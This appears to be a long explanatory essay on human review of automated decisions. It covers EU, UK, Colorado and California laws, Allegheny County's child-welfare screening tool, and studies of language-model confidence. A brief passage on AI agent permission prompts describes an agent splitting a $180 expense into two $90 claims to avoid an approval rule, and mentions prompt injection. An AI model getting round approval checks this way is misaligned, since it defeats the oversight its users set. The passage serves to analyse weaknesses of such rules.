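Dignity is a vague guide to handoffs. Cen and Raghavan concede that people have invoked it for conflicting ends, and respecting it doesn't obviously require a human. An applicant may get less recognition from an official who stamps forms all day than from software that prompts her to describe her circumstances.

The argument from consent is that agreeing to an automated decision means little unless the person could have chosen another kind. A borrower might find a lender that uses different software, but a family that needs subsidised rice can't find another state government. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), a law review article on which Cen and Raghavan draw, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban point out that a right to contest gives people some recourse without making them give up the service.

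Kaminski and Urban also expect a fair way to contest decisions to make the system seem more legitimate. But an appeals desk could seem fair without changing any decisions, so perceived legitimacy is weak evidence that an appeal works. Correcting errors matters more, especially when many agencies use the same software. Cen and Raghavan describe a welfare algorithm that wrongly flags a few people as likely fraudsters, so every agency that uses it turns them down. Later versions learn from data on the people who did get benefits, so the mistake can persist, but a successful challenge could stop it from being repeated.

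### The case for a well-calibrated machine instead

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that such arguments justify a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he compares machines with the humans who would replace them. Those humans also generalise about groups, and their reasoning can also be hard to inspect. A human decision may not be the best way to give people accuracy, reasons or a chance to take part. Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

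The food card example shows how costly human review could be. Suppose reviewers judge 90% of files correctly, for eligible and ineligible families alike.

| Who gets a human review | Eligible families refused | Ineligible families granted a card | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The 40 families who ask | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| All 1,000 families | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Reviewing everyone more than triples the errors, because the reviewers wrongly grant cards to 10% of a very large group. Reviewing only the families who ask reduces the errors. Huq's objection is therefore much stronger against having a human make every decision than against providing a human on request.

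It also depends on treating wrong refusals and wrong grants as equally bad. With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrong refusal, 0.1 for a wrong grant and 0.01 for a handoff, leaving every decision to the model gives a total loss of 30, reviewing everyone gives 22.7, and reviewing only those who ask gives 21.7.

A right to good calibration wouldn't protect the 25 families with someone else's car on their record, since a perfectly calibrated model refused them all. They need a way to get z to a decision-maker that can act on it, but that decision-maker doesn't have to be human. Cen and Raghavan argued in 2022 that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, whereas a judge can consider a new kind of fact, such as a defendant's volunteer work. Scoring models do have fixed inputs, but a language model can now read a letter about a mistaken match.

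The argument from private information supports a right to be heard. Whether the listener should be a human depends on what the software can't do. The software might lack the authority to overrule the record, or be unable to check the family's story with the vehicle registry. It might also be too easy to fool with a well-written lie.

### What three laws require

Legislators in the EU, the UK and Colorado have chosen a human to trigger the handoff. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

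When an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide at least "the right to obtain human intervention" (quoted in Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*), which a person can request without giving reasons. She must also be able to express a view, which lets her supply facts missing from the record, and to contest the decision with reasons. Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance points to an internal review without specifying how to carry it out. Under Article 12, the organisation has a month to report what it has done about a request, and can extend that by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

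Article 22(3) doesn't directly cover automated decisions that a statute authorises a welfare office to make. The GDPR leaves the safeguards for those decisions to the statute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which govern when solely automated decisions are allowed, but left paragraph 3 unchanged.

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a larger gap. In Telangana an official took part in every case, so a European office run the same way could argue that the article didn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

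The UK's replacement for Article 22 has been in force since 5 February 2026. It allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards don't depend on contract or consent, so they cover welfare decisions too. Article 22A counts a decision as solely automated if no human had meaningful involvement, so token human approval doesn't exempt the organisation.

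Colorado's law covers more decisions and requires more of the reviewer. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a job, a home, a loan or a public benefit, even if a human makes the final choice. The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. The rules presume that a score influenced a decision if the organisation reviewed the score before or during the decision. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed other substantial information and had the time and authority to do so.

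The right to a review begins only after an adverse outcome. Within 30 days of the decision, the operator must describe the software's role and explain the person's rights and how to use them. The person can then request a human review, and the act doesn't require a reason. The adopted rules give the operator 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, according to Staney. An applicant who asks as soon as her notice arrives might wait 75 days from the original decision.

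| | EU: Article 22(3) | UK: Article 22C | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The organisation responsible for the data | The organisation responsible for the data | The organisation using the software |
| Which decisions | Significant, solely automated decisions based on contract or consent | Significant, solely automated decisions | Adverse decisions that software materially influenced |
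| Time limit | One month to respond, with extensions | None in the article | 30 days for the notice, 45 for the review |
| Reason needed to get a human | No | No | No |
| How the reviewer must work | Not specified | Not specified | Must consider primary evidence and not default to the software's output |

Colorado's reviewer must also have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in the review.

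But several clauses in the act narrow the right. The operator must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act also excludes some technology used for fraud prevention and identity verification, so an agency with software like Samagra Vedika might not have to offer a review at all. A person can correct false data but not a prediction or a score. A family could correct a record that wrongly listed a car, but might have no right to correct the score that matched the family to the car's owner.

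Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the act gives people no new right to sue. For the act's first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants at least a year's delay after the final rules come out. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

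### Who carries the burden

In all three places, the affected person has to ask for a human, and she may be the least able to do so. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights as barriers to appealing in court. They also cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US state governments had failed to tell people about automated decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal.

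Appealing can also be difficult. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users in which some said their platform had no review process. Many of the 230 who had appealed faced problems such as a lack of instructions or no reply. If the missing fact is an illness or a disability, disclosing it may expose the person to stigma.

This objection also weakens the argument from private information. A mother who is in hospital when the refusal arrives may know what is wrong with the record, but the reviewer can't use what she knows if she can't send it. Requests will come disproportionately from people with time, confidence or help.

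One reply is to pair the right with a duty to offer, which would require the operator to tell each person what the record shows and how to reach a human. Colorado's notice and the UK's duty to provide information cover part of this. In a comment, Thornhill asks Colorado for more, including the specific reasons for each decision and protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

An operator could also offer a human check before refusing anyone. A message might read, "Our records show that your household owns a car. Is that right?" A family could answer in one word and keep its rice while somebody checked, unlike Bismillah Bee, who lost her ration first.

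Making it easier to ask will also attract more weak claims. Suppose the message doubles the number of eligible families who ask, from 10 to 20, and raises the number of ineligible ones from 30 to 100. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, 12 eligible families would still be without a card and 10 ineligible families would get one. Total errors would fall only from 24 to 22, and the review load would triple. But wrong refusals would fall from 21 to 12, which matters most if going hungry is worse than receiving a card in error.

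Even a well-designed offer of human review works only if someone responds, so it can't help a family that has moved and never gets the message. For them, the operator would need a rule that sends the case to a reviewer without a request.

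## The case for rules set in advance, and which cases they miss

A fixed rule can help a family that never received a message. If an official must confirm who owns a car before the state refuses anyone because of it, the check happens even if the family says nothing and the software reports no uncertainty.

Rules can also reflect stakes that a confidence score leaves out. Chow's method can account for stakes, but only after somebody has decided how bad each error is. A rule that a doctor must review every refused operation records that judgement crudely, but it still works if the model's probabilities are wrong.

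Outsiders can check whether an operator followed such a rule, because either a doctor signed the refusal or nobody did. Auditing a confidence threshold takes more work, since the auditor needs the right answers for a sample of cases to find out whether low scores go with errors. (A signature proves only that the handoff happened, and a reviewer can sign without looking.)

However, a rule that uses only the record lacks the same information as the model, so it can't tell the 1,000 families with a car on file apart. But it can order someone to collect the missing fact. Suppose an official checks every household and correctly establishes whether it owns a car. The state then grants cards to the 25 families without a car, of whom 24 are eligible, and refuses the other 975, of whom 6 are eligible. Errors fall from 30 to 7.

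With the earlier losses of 1 for a wrong refusal and 0.1 for a wrong grant, those 7 errors add up to a loss of 6.1. If each check adds 0.01, the total is 16.1, compared with 21.7 for reviewing only the families who ask. But visiting a home takes longer than reading a file, and the advantage disappears once each check adds more than about 0.016. Telangana had a rule like this on paper, but according to Bismillah Bee, nobody came to check.

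### What can set off a rule

| What sets it off | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome | A clinician must decide every refusal of care on medical grounds (California's SB 1120) | Wrong approvals |
| An action | An AI agent needs approval before it sends an invitation | Harm done through permitted actions |
| A score | A high risk score makes a child-welfare investigation the default (Allegheny County) | People with little data on file |
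| A fact on file | A child under 4 in the household means a home visit (Allegheny County) | Children just over the age limit |
| Words in a conversation | A chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (California's SB 243) | People who put it differently |
| Chance | Reviewers re-examine a random sample of food-aid cases (the US programme SNAP) | Most individual errors |

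A rule based on a score may select very different cases from the model's own trigger, even though the two can look alike. Allegheny County and the Swedish breast-screening trial both single out the cases with the highest risk scores rather than the most uncertain ones.

Random sampling catches few of the individual errors, but it is useful for estimating how common they are. If 300 of 10,000 refusals are wrong and reviewers recheck 500 at random, they will find about 15 of the 300. Finding 15 errors in 500 puts the true error rate at roughly 1.5% to 4.5%. SNAP's rules require states to sample households they refused or cut off as well as those they paid, so wrong refusals show up even if nobody appeals.

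### California's rule for medical refusals

US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. Josh Becker, the state senator behind SB 1120, cited those figures to support the law, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). Appeals could therefore have overturned fewer than 0.2% of the denials.

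The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) requires human judgment whether or not anyone appeals. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software used in the process can't base its output solely on group data, a requirement close to the individualisation that Cen and Raghavan want.

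The act also requires that a written refusal to a physician give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Regulators can inspect the software, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime.

The act is less clear about whether software may approve care by itself. One sentence bars software only from denying, delaying or modifying care. The next reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, but refers back to an older clause that covers only denials and modifications. If that reference limits the requirement to denials and modifications, no clinician has to review a wrong approval, such as one for needless surgery.

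The rule also depends on the grounds for refusal. An insurer that refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it or a form is missing hasn't made a finding about medical necessity, so software could still wrongly refuse a treatment on those grounds without a clinician seeing the case.

Other states have passed similar laws. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven, including one in Alabama that took effect on 1 October. Alabama's *SB63* likewise requires a licensed professional to decide whenever an insurer denies, delays or modifies a prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity.

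### California's rule for discipline and dismissal

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will apply a similar idea to the workplace from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't corroborate the decision, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

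Under the act, the human may corroborate the output with personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence, but also with data that the system itself collected or used. The June version of the bill was stricter and required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947* (2026).

The same analysis gives an example where this change could matter. An AI camera system in a company's delivery vans lowered drivers' safety scores when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video could see what had happened, but one who only compared the score with, say, a log of sudden stops would find that the two agreed. The final text seems to allow either kind of check. The drivers lost a bonus, and the act doesn't make clear whether that counts as discipline.

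Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways. The June version expressly covered independent contractors and "deactivation", which can mean shutting a gig worker out of an app. The final act protects "employees", and its duty to corroborate refers only to discipline and termination. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers sue. Now only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the rules, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

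One provision does help workers. Once the enforcer shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. This matters because the employer holds the records. But the act doesn't define "primarily", and the employer makes the initial judgement about whether it relied primarily on the system. If it decides it didn't, it may never seek corroboration.

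### Europe's two-person check

Most of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about making a handoff possible. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand the output, override it and stop the system. The paragraphs that set these requirements don't specify which cases a human must handle.

Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* sets a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. However confident the system is, an organisation can't act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the serious consequences of an incorrect match as the reason for this requirement.

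How much a second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If blurry photographs mislead them both, the figure stays near 10%. Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each person independently rejects 5% of correct matches, at least one of them will reject 9.75%. The recital allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who has already seen its answer.

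EU or national law can lift the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rule also applies only when the system finds a match, so nobody has to check a case in which it failed to recognise someone.

An amending regulation postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

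### How well a score threshold picks cases

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the few operators that publish enough to show whether a rule picks the right cases. When someone phones its hotline about possible child neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines county records about the people involved into a score from 1 to 20. The current version estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

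Under the current rule, a report defaults to "investigate" if it scores 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16. Staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to dismiss such a report. The rule sets in advance which cases need more attention, though it isn't a handoff in the strict sense because humans make every decision. Researchers have tested whom it flags.

According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners dismissed one in four of the highest-risk reports and investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones before the county adopted the tool in 2016. "Risk" here means the tool's own score, so the comparison is valid only if the score is right.

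A software fault allowed a better test. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores on some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. At the time, the software labelled reports with high enough scores "mandatory screen-in".

| Reports | Share investigated |
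|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool | About 45% |
| Reports that met the threshold when recalculated, before the tool | 58% |
| Reports that met the threshold when recalculated, after the tool | 71% |
| All reports shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |

Staff caught some of the false alarms, since they investigated wrongly flagged reports less often than flagged reports in general, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged ones. These investigations burden families, whereas a human check on a food card can only delay or prevent a refusal. The flag wasn't necessarily the reason for an investigation, though, because a wrongly flagged report may still have had a fairly high correct score.

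Staff did better with the reports that the rule missed. When the fault hid a score that should have triggered the rule, they investigated about as often as when the label appeared. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with understated scores and around 30% of the others. Investigators, who never see the score, then accepted more than half of the understated group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

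This is good evidence that people can make up for a faulty threshold if they are free to act on cases below it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners had learned the job without a score and could still look up the original records. New staff might not do as well. Their test also measures departures from the score the software should have shown, and that score can itself be wrong about a child.

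For the first few months, the county produced a score only if its records already included a child named in the report. This left many newborns and infants, who face the highest rates of maltreatment and death, without scores even when the county knew a great deal about their parents. Changing the threshold would not have helped, because a child without a score can't meet any threshold. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the county quickly judged the requirement too restrictive and began to use adults' records as well.

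Until 2016, the county also required staff to visit any household with a child under 7 before dismissing a report. It then lowered the limit to under 4. Among children aged 4 to 6 whose reports it dismissed, the chance of a new report within two months rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The county introduced the scoring tool at the same time, so the new limit may not be the whole cause, but only the age group that had lost the automatic visit showed this rise.

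The evidence is less clear on whether the score threshold sends investigators to families who need help. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the county adopted the tool, the share of investigations leading to a new case for services rose from 18% to 21%. A later Stanford evaluation, summarised in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), found an 8-point fall. Case openings also fell for abuse reports, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score, so the fall probably came from other changes in policy.

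The threshold did make decisions more even across racial groups. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that among reports with the highest scores, the gap between how often the county investigated reports about Black and white children narrowed by 8.8 percentage points, or 83%. The county appears to have achieved this partly by investigating more high-scoring reports about white children. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool.)

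The score may still be biased. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which the tool's predicted decisions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Both findings can be true, because staff using a tool can treat groups more evenly than either the staff or the tool would alone.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes reports that US Justice Department attorneys were considering whether the tool discriminates against people with disabilities, because it uses records of public benefits that are strongly correlated with disability. The score draws on more data about families that rely on public services, and this also affects any rule based on the score.

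### Permission prompts

When AI agents write code or manage files, someone has to choose which actions need a human. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets users set many actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation, and the approval prompt then appears however confident the model is.

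One weakness is that the user may be prompted repeatedly. A long task can involve dozens of actions, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. Its coding tool therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before work starts. The user then makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, but this review can't cover a problem that appears only halfway through the task.

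A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. If one of 50 proposed actions is harmful, a perfectly careful user still approves 98% of them, only two percentage points less than a user who approves everything. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to insert harmful test actions and count how many of them users reject.

Rules about actions also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps. If a company requires approval for any expense over $100, an agent that splits a $180 bill into two $90 claims won't trigger the rule. An agent that may read email and post to a website without approval could publish private information from an email. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent processes, makes such sequences more likely.

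The model's own judgement can cover some of the cases that rules set in advance miss. Anthropic found that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt Claude only slightly more often. Claude's pauses therefore respond to difficulty in a way that a fixed list of actions doesn't, though the finding doesn't show how many of the pauses were necessary.

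### Words that suggest a crisis

A chatbot conversation about suicide is a strong case for a fixed rule, because the stakes are extreme and someone in danger may not ask for help. As signed in 2025, California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts.

A referral that only gives someone a phone number fails the strict test for a handoff in *SCOPE*, but a rule that connected the user to a counsellor would pass. Connecting users directly would make false alarms more disruptive, because a user can dismiss a mistaken message in a moment, while a mistaken transfer takes up a counsellor's time.

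Rare events make false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million conversations are in real danger, and compare a broad rule with a narrow one:

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in danger that it flags | 80% | 50% |
| Share of other conversations that it flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| People in danger flagged | 800 | 500 |
| People in danger missed | 200 | 500 |
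| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |

Under the broad rule, only about one flagged conversation in 13 involves someone in danger. The narrow rule raises that to one in three but misses 300 more people. The broad rule is easy to defend if it only displays a message. But if it sends each flagged conversation to a counsellor, the service needs about seven times as many staff as under the narrow rule, and a queue could delay help for the people who need it most.

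The wording of the rule affects whom it flags and whom it misses. A simple list of phrases would flag a novelist writing a death scene or a nurse asking about overdoses, but miss a user who says that everyone will be better off soon. A classifier that uses the whole conversation could handle all three better, but then the rule depends on a model's score again. The operator can decide in advance what happens after a flag, but can't list every way a person might express despair.

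### Who sets the rules

The operator pays for reviews, so it has a reason to write rules that rarely send anyone to a human. Suppose a clinician's review costs an insurer $50 and a treatment it refused costs $5,000. If the treatment is worth at least its price to the patient, the review is worthwhile whenever clinicians overturn more than one refusal in 100. But each overturned refusal costs the insurer another $5,000, so an insurer that considers only its own money would never pay for the review unless wrong refusals also led to fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

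Public agencies face limits too. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it adopted its tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it investigates as many as its resources allow. Even when an agency acts in good faith, its threshold can reflect the number of investigators as much as the danger to children.

The best argument for rules set in advance is that a legislature can require a minimum level of human review from every operator. SB 1120 does this for cases where insurers refuse to cover medical care, and an insurer can't escape the duty by deciding that its software is accurate. A minimum also keeps competitors from undercutting a careful operator by skipping reviews.

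Legislators face pressure over costs as well, though. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, and the independent investigation was gone by the time Newsom signed it. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, points out that the earlier bill would have told workers about the software in advance, whereas SB 947 requires notice only after a decision. Penalties matter too. If corroborating a dismissal takes $100 of staff time, a $500 fine alone makes compliance the cheaper choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. (Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.)

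When rules conflict, the law overrides a developer's terms or an operator's policy. SB 947 lets cities and counties give employees more protection, but some federal requirements on aircraft and defence override it. A union can also waive the act in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly and offers its own protection from algorithmic management.

The developer comes next, because it decides what the product can do. Article 14 relies on this by having the developer build oversight measures into a high-risk system or specify measures for the operator to carry out. An operator can usually add to the developer's rules, for example by blocking an action that the product would allow with approval, but it can remove them only where the developer allows it. The developer has less control over models with downloadable weights, since an operator that runs its own copy can remove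 software checks, though it is still bound by its legal duties.

A stricter review rule can also be unlawful if it delays decisions too long. SB 1120 gives a health plan five business days to decide most requests once it has the necessary information, and no more than 72 hours when a delay would seriously threaten the patient's health. An insurer that adds a second or third reviewer must still meet these deadlines.

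## Do models know when they are wrong?

A fixed rule can hand off a case regardless of the model's score. The model's own trigger relies on the score alone, so it works only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. A classifier that reads mammograms produces a score along with its answer. A language model writes text, so the operator must choose how to get a score from it, and the choice matters a great deal.

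### Four ways to get a score

Suppose an operator asks a language model whether a pay slip puts a family over the income limit for a benefit.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer is a single word and "yes" has a probability of 0.9, the operator can use 90% as the score. These *token probabilities* work less well for long answers. If each token in a 200-token explanation has a probability of 0.99, the whole explanation has a probability of only about 13%, even if every sentence is right. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability between them.

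*Agreement across samples* avoids both problems. The operator asks the question ten times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If eight of the ten put the family over the limit, the score is 80%. But ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *self-verification*, the operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold token probabilities, so their customers can use only stated confidence and agreement.

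A threshold depends more on the order of the scores than on their exact values, so researchers usually measure that order with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher.

### Which scores predict mistakes

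Agreement among a model's repeated answers did best in the largest recent comparison. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) draws on 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 models with downloadable weights. Agreement across ten samples was close to the actual share of right answers, even on hard questions. Stated confidence, self-verification and a refined form of token probability mostly failed.

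The likely cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In many models it put almost all the probability on one option, so right and wrong answers both scored close to 100%. Some models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and kept usable probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early.

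Müller and colleagues judged the methods on calibration, which doesn't measure how well each one ranks answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also tested ranking. It compared 21 methods on trivia, arithmetic and programming. Two methods based on agreement performed best overall, though results varied by task.

Agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If it misreads the same line of the pay slip in all ten samples, the wrong answer scores 100%.

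Self-verification seems to have a similar problem. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested it on five small models against a baseline of token probabilities averaged over the length of the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, self-verification raised one model's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667 and lowered another's from 0.562 to 0.363. A model may catch a reasoning error when it checks its answer, but a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat the mistake when checking. Adding up the tokens' log-probabilities, which requires no second check, often did better on TruthfulQA.

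Most of those models are small. Recent tests of large commercial models mostly use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of these models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser would.

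Even when a model is usually right, its stated confidence may be useless as a trigger for handoff. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. In the harder version of the test, where the evidence was buried, the model gave 118 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and about 22 of them were wrong. It gave only five answers a confidence between 60 and 89, and four of them were wrong. Among these 123 answers, handing off those below 90 would catch four of about 26 mistakes, a catch rate of about 15%. Claude Fable 5's scores were more widely spread, and they were close to well calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

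Other models are badly overconfident but still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed the unsuitable ones, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9. Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use those forecasts to choose which problems to give the model, but an operator who let it handle every problem it rated at 75% or higher would get mostly failures.

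Models also overestimate their chances of success on more routine work when they forecast before starting. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its forecast, but by less than its success rate fell.

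A model's confidence scores sometimes fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could work out an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher on wrong answers. An operator who sent the low-confidence answers on this task to reviewers would catch no more errors than by picking answers at random with some of these models, and fewer with others. Since a score can work on geometry problems and fail on guessing ages, operators have to test it on the kinds of cases they handle.

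### Whether models act on their confidence

So far the operator has applied the threshold, but a model can also decide for itself when to abstain, and there is now good evidence that confidence drives that decision. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability it gave its answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round was a far better predictor of which questions it skipped than question difficulty was.

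To show that confidence affects whether a model abstains, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could change. They averaged that activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, then took the difference. All 50 answers were right, so the difference reflected confidence and not accuracy. The model abstained on 7.0% of new questions when they added this difference to its activity, and on 66.5% when they subtracted it.

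But abstaining more often improved accuracy only a little. Gemma was right on 53.7% of the questions it answered when the researchers boosted its confidence, and on 59.2% when they suppressed it. A model can act on its confidence even if that confidence poorly predicts whether it is right.

GPT-4o wasn't very selective either. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. With the option to abstain, it skipped 566 of the 1,000 and got 69.1% of the rest right. If it would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, about 337 of the 566 it skipped would have been right. (The prompt also warned, falsely, that some questions might have no right answer, which may have made the model too cautious.)

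A threshold outside the model could have done better. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's token probabilities. If those probabilities ranked the answers to these 1,000 questions that well, the 434 highest-scoring answers would have included at most 81 mistakes, making at least 81% of them right. Any more mistakes among those 434 would place too many wrong answers above right ones for the AUROC to reach 0.90.

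Putting the threshold in the prompt has a different effect. Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given percentage. When the prompt set the threshold at 46%, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer on questions where its confidence was 80%. Other models responded differently to this kind of instruction, so an operator that changes models can't assume that the old prompt will produce the same number of handoffs.

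### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing about the answer scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the operator wants before the model answers. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

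p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t. If the operator wants 75% confidence, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the blind guess is now worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2. For 90% confidence, a wrong answer costs 9 points. With no penalty, t is 0 and answering always pays. (This is Chow's rule again, with a handoff price of 1 − t.)

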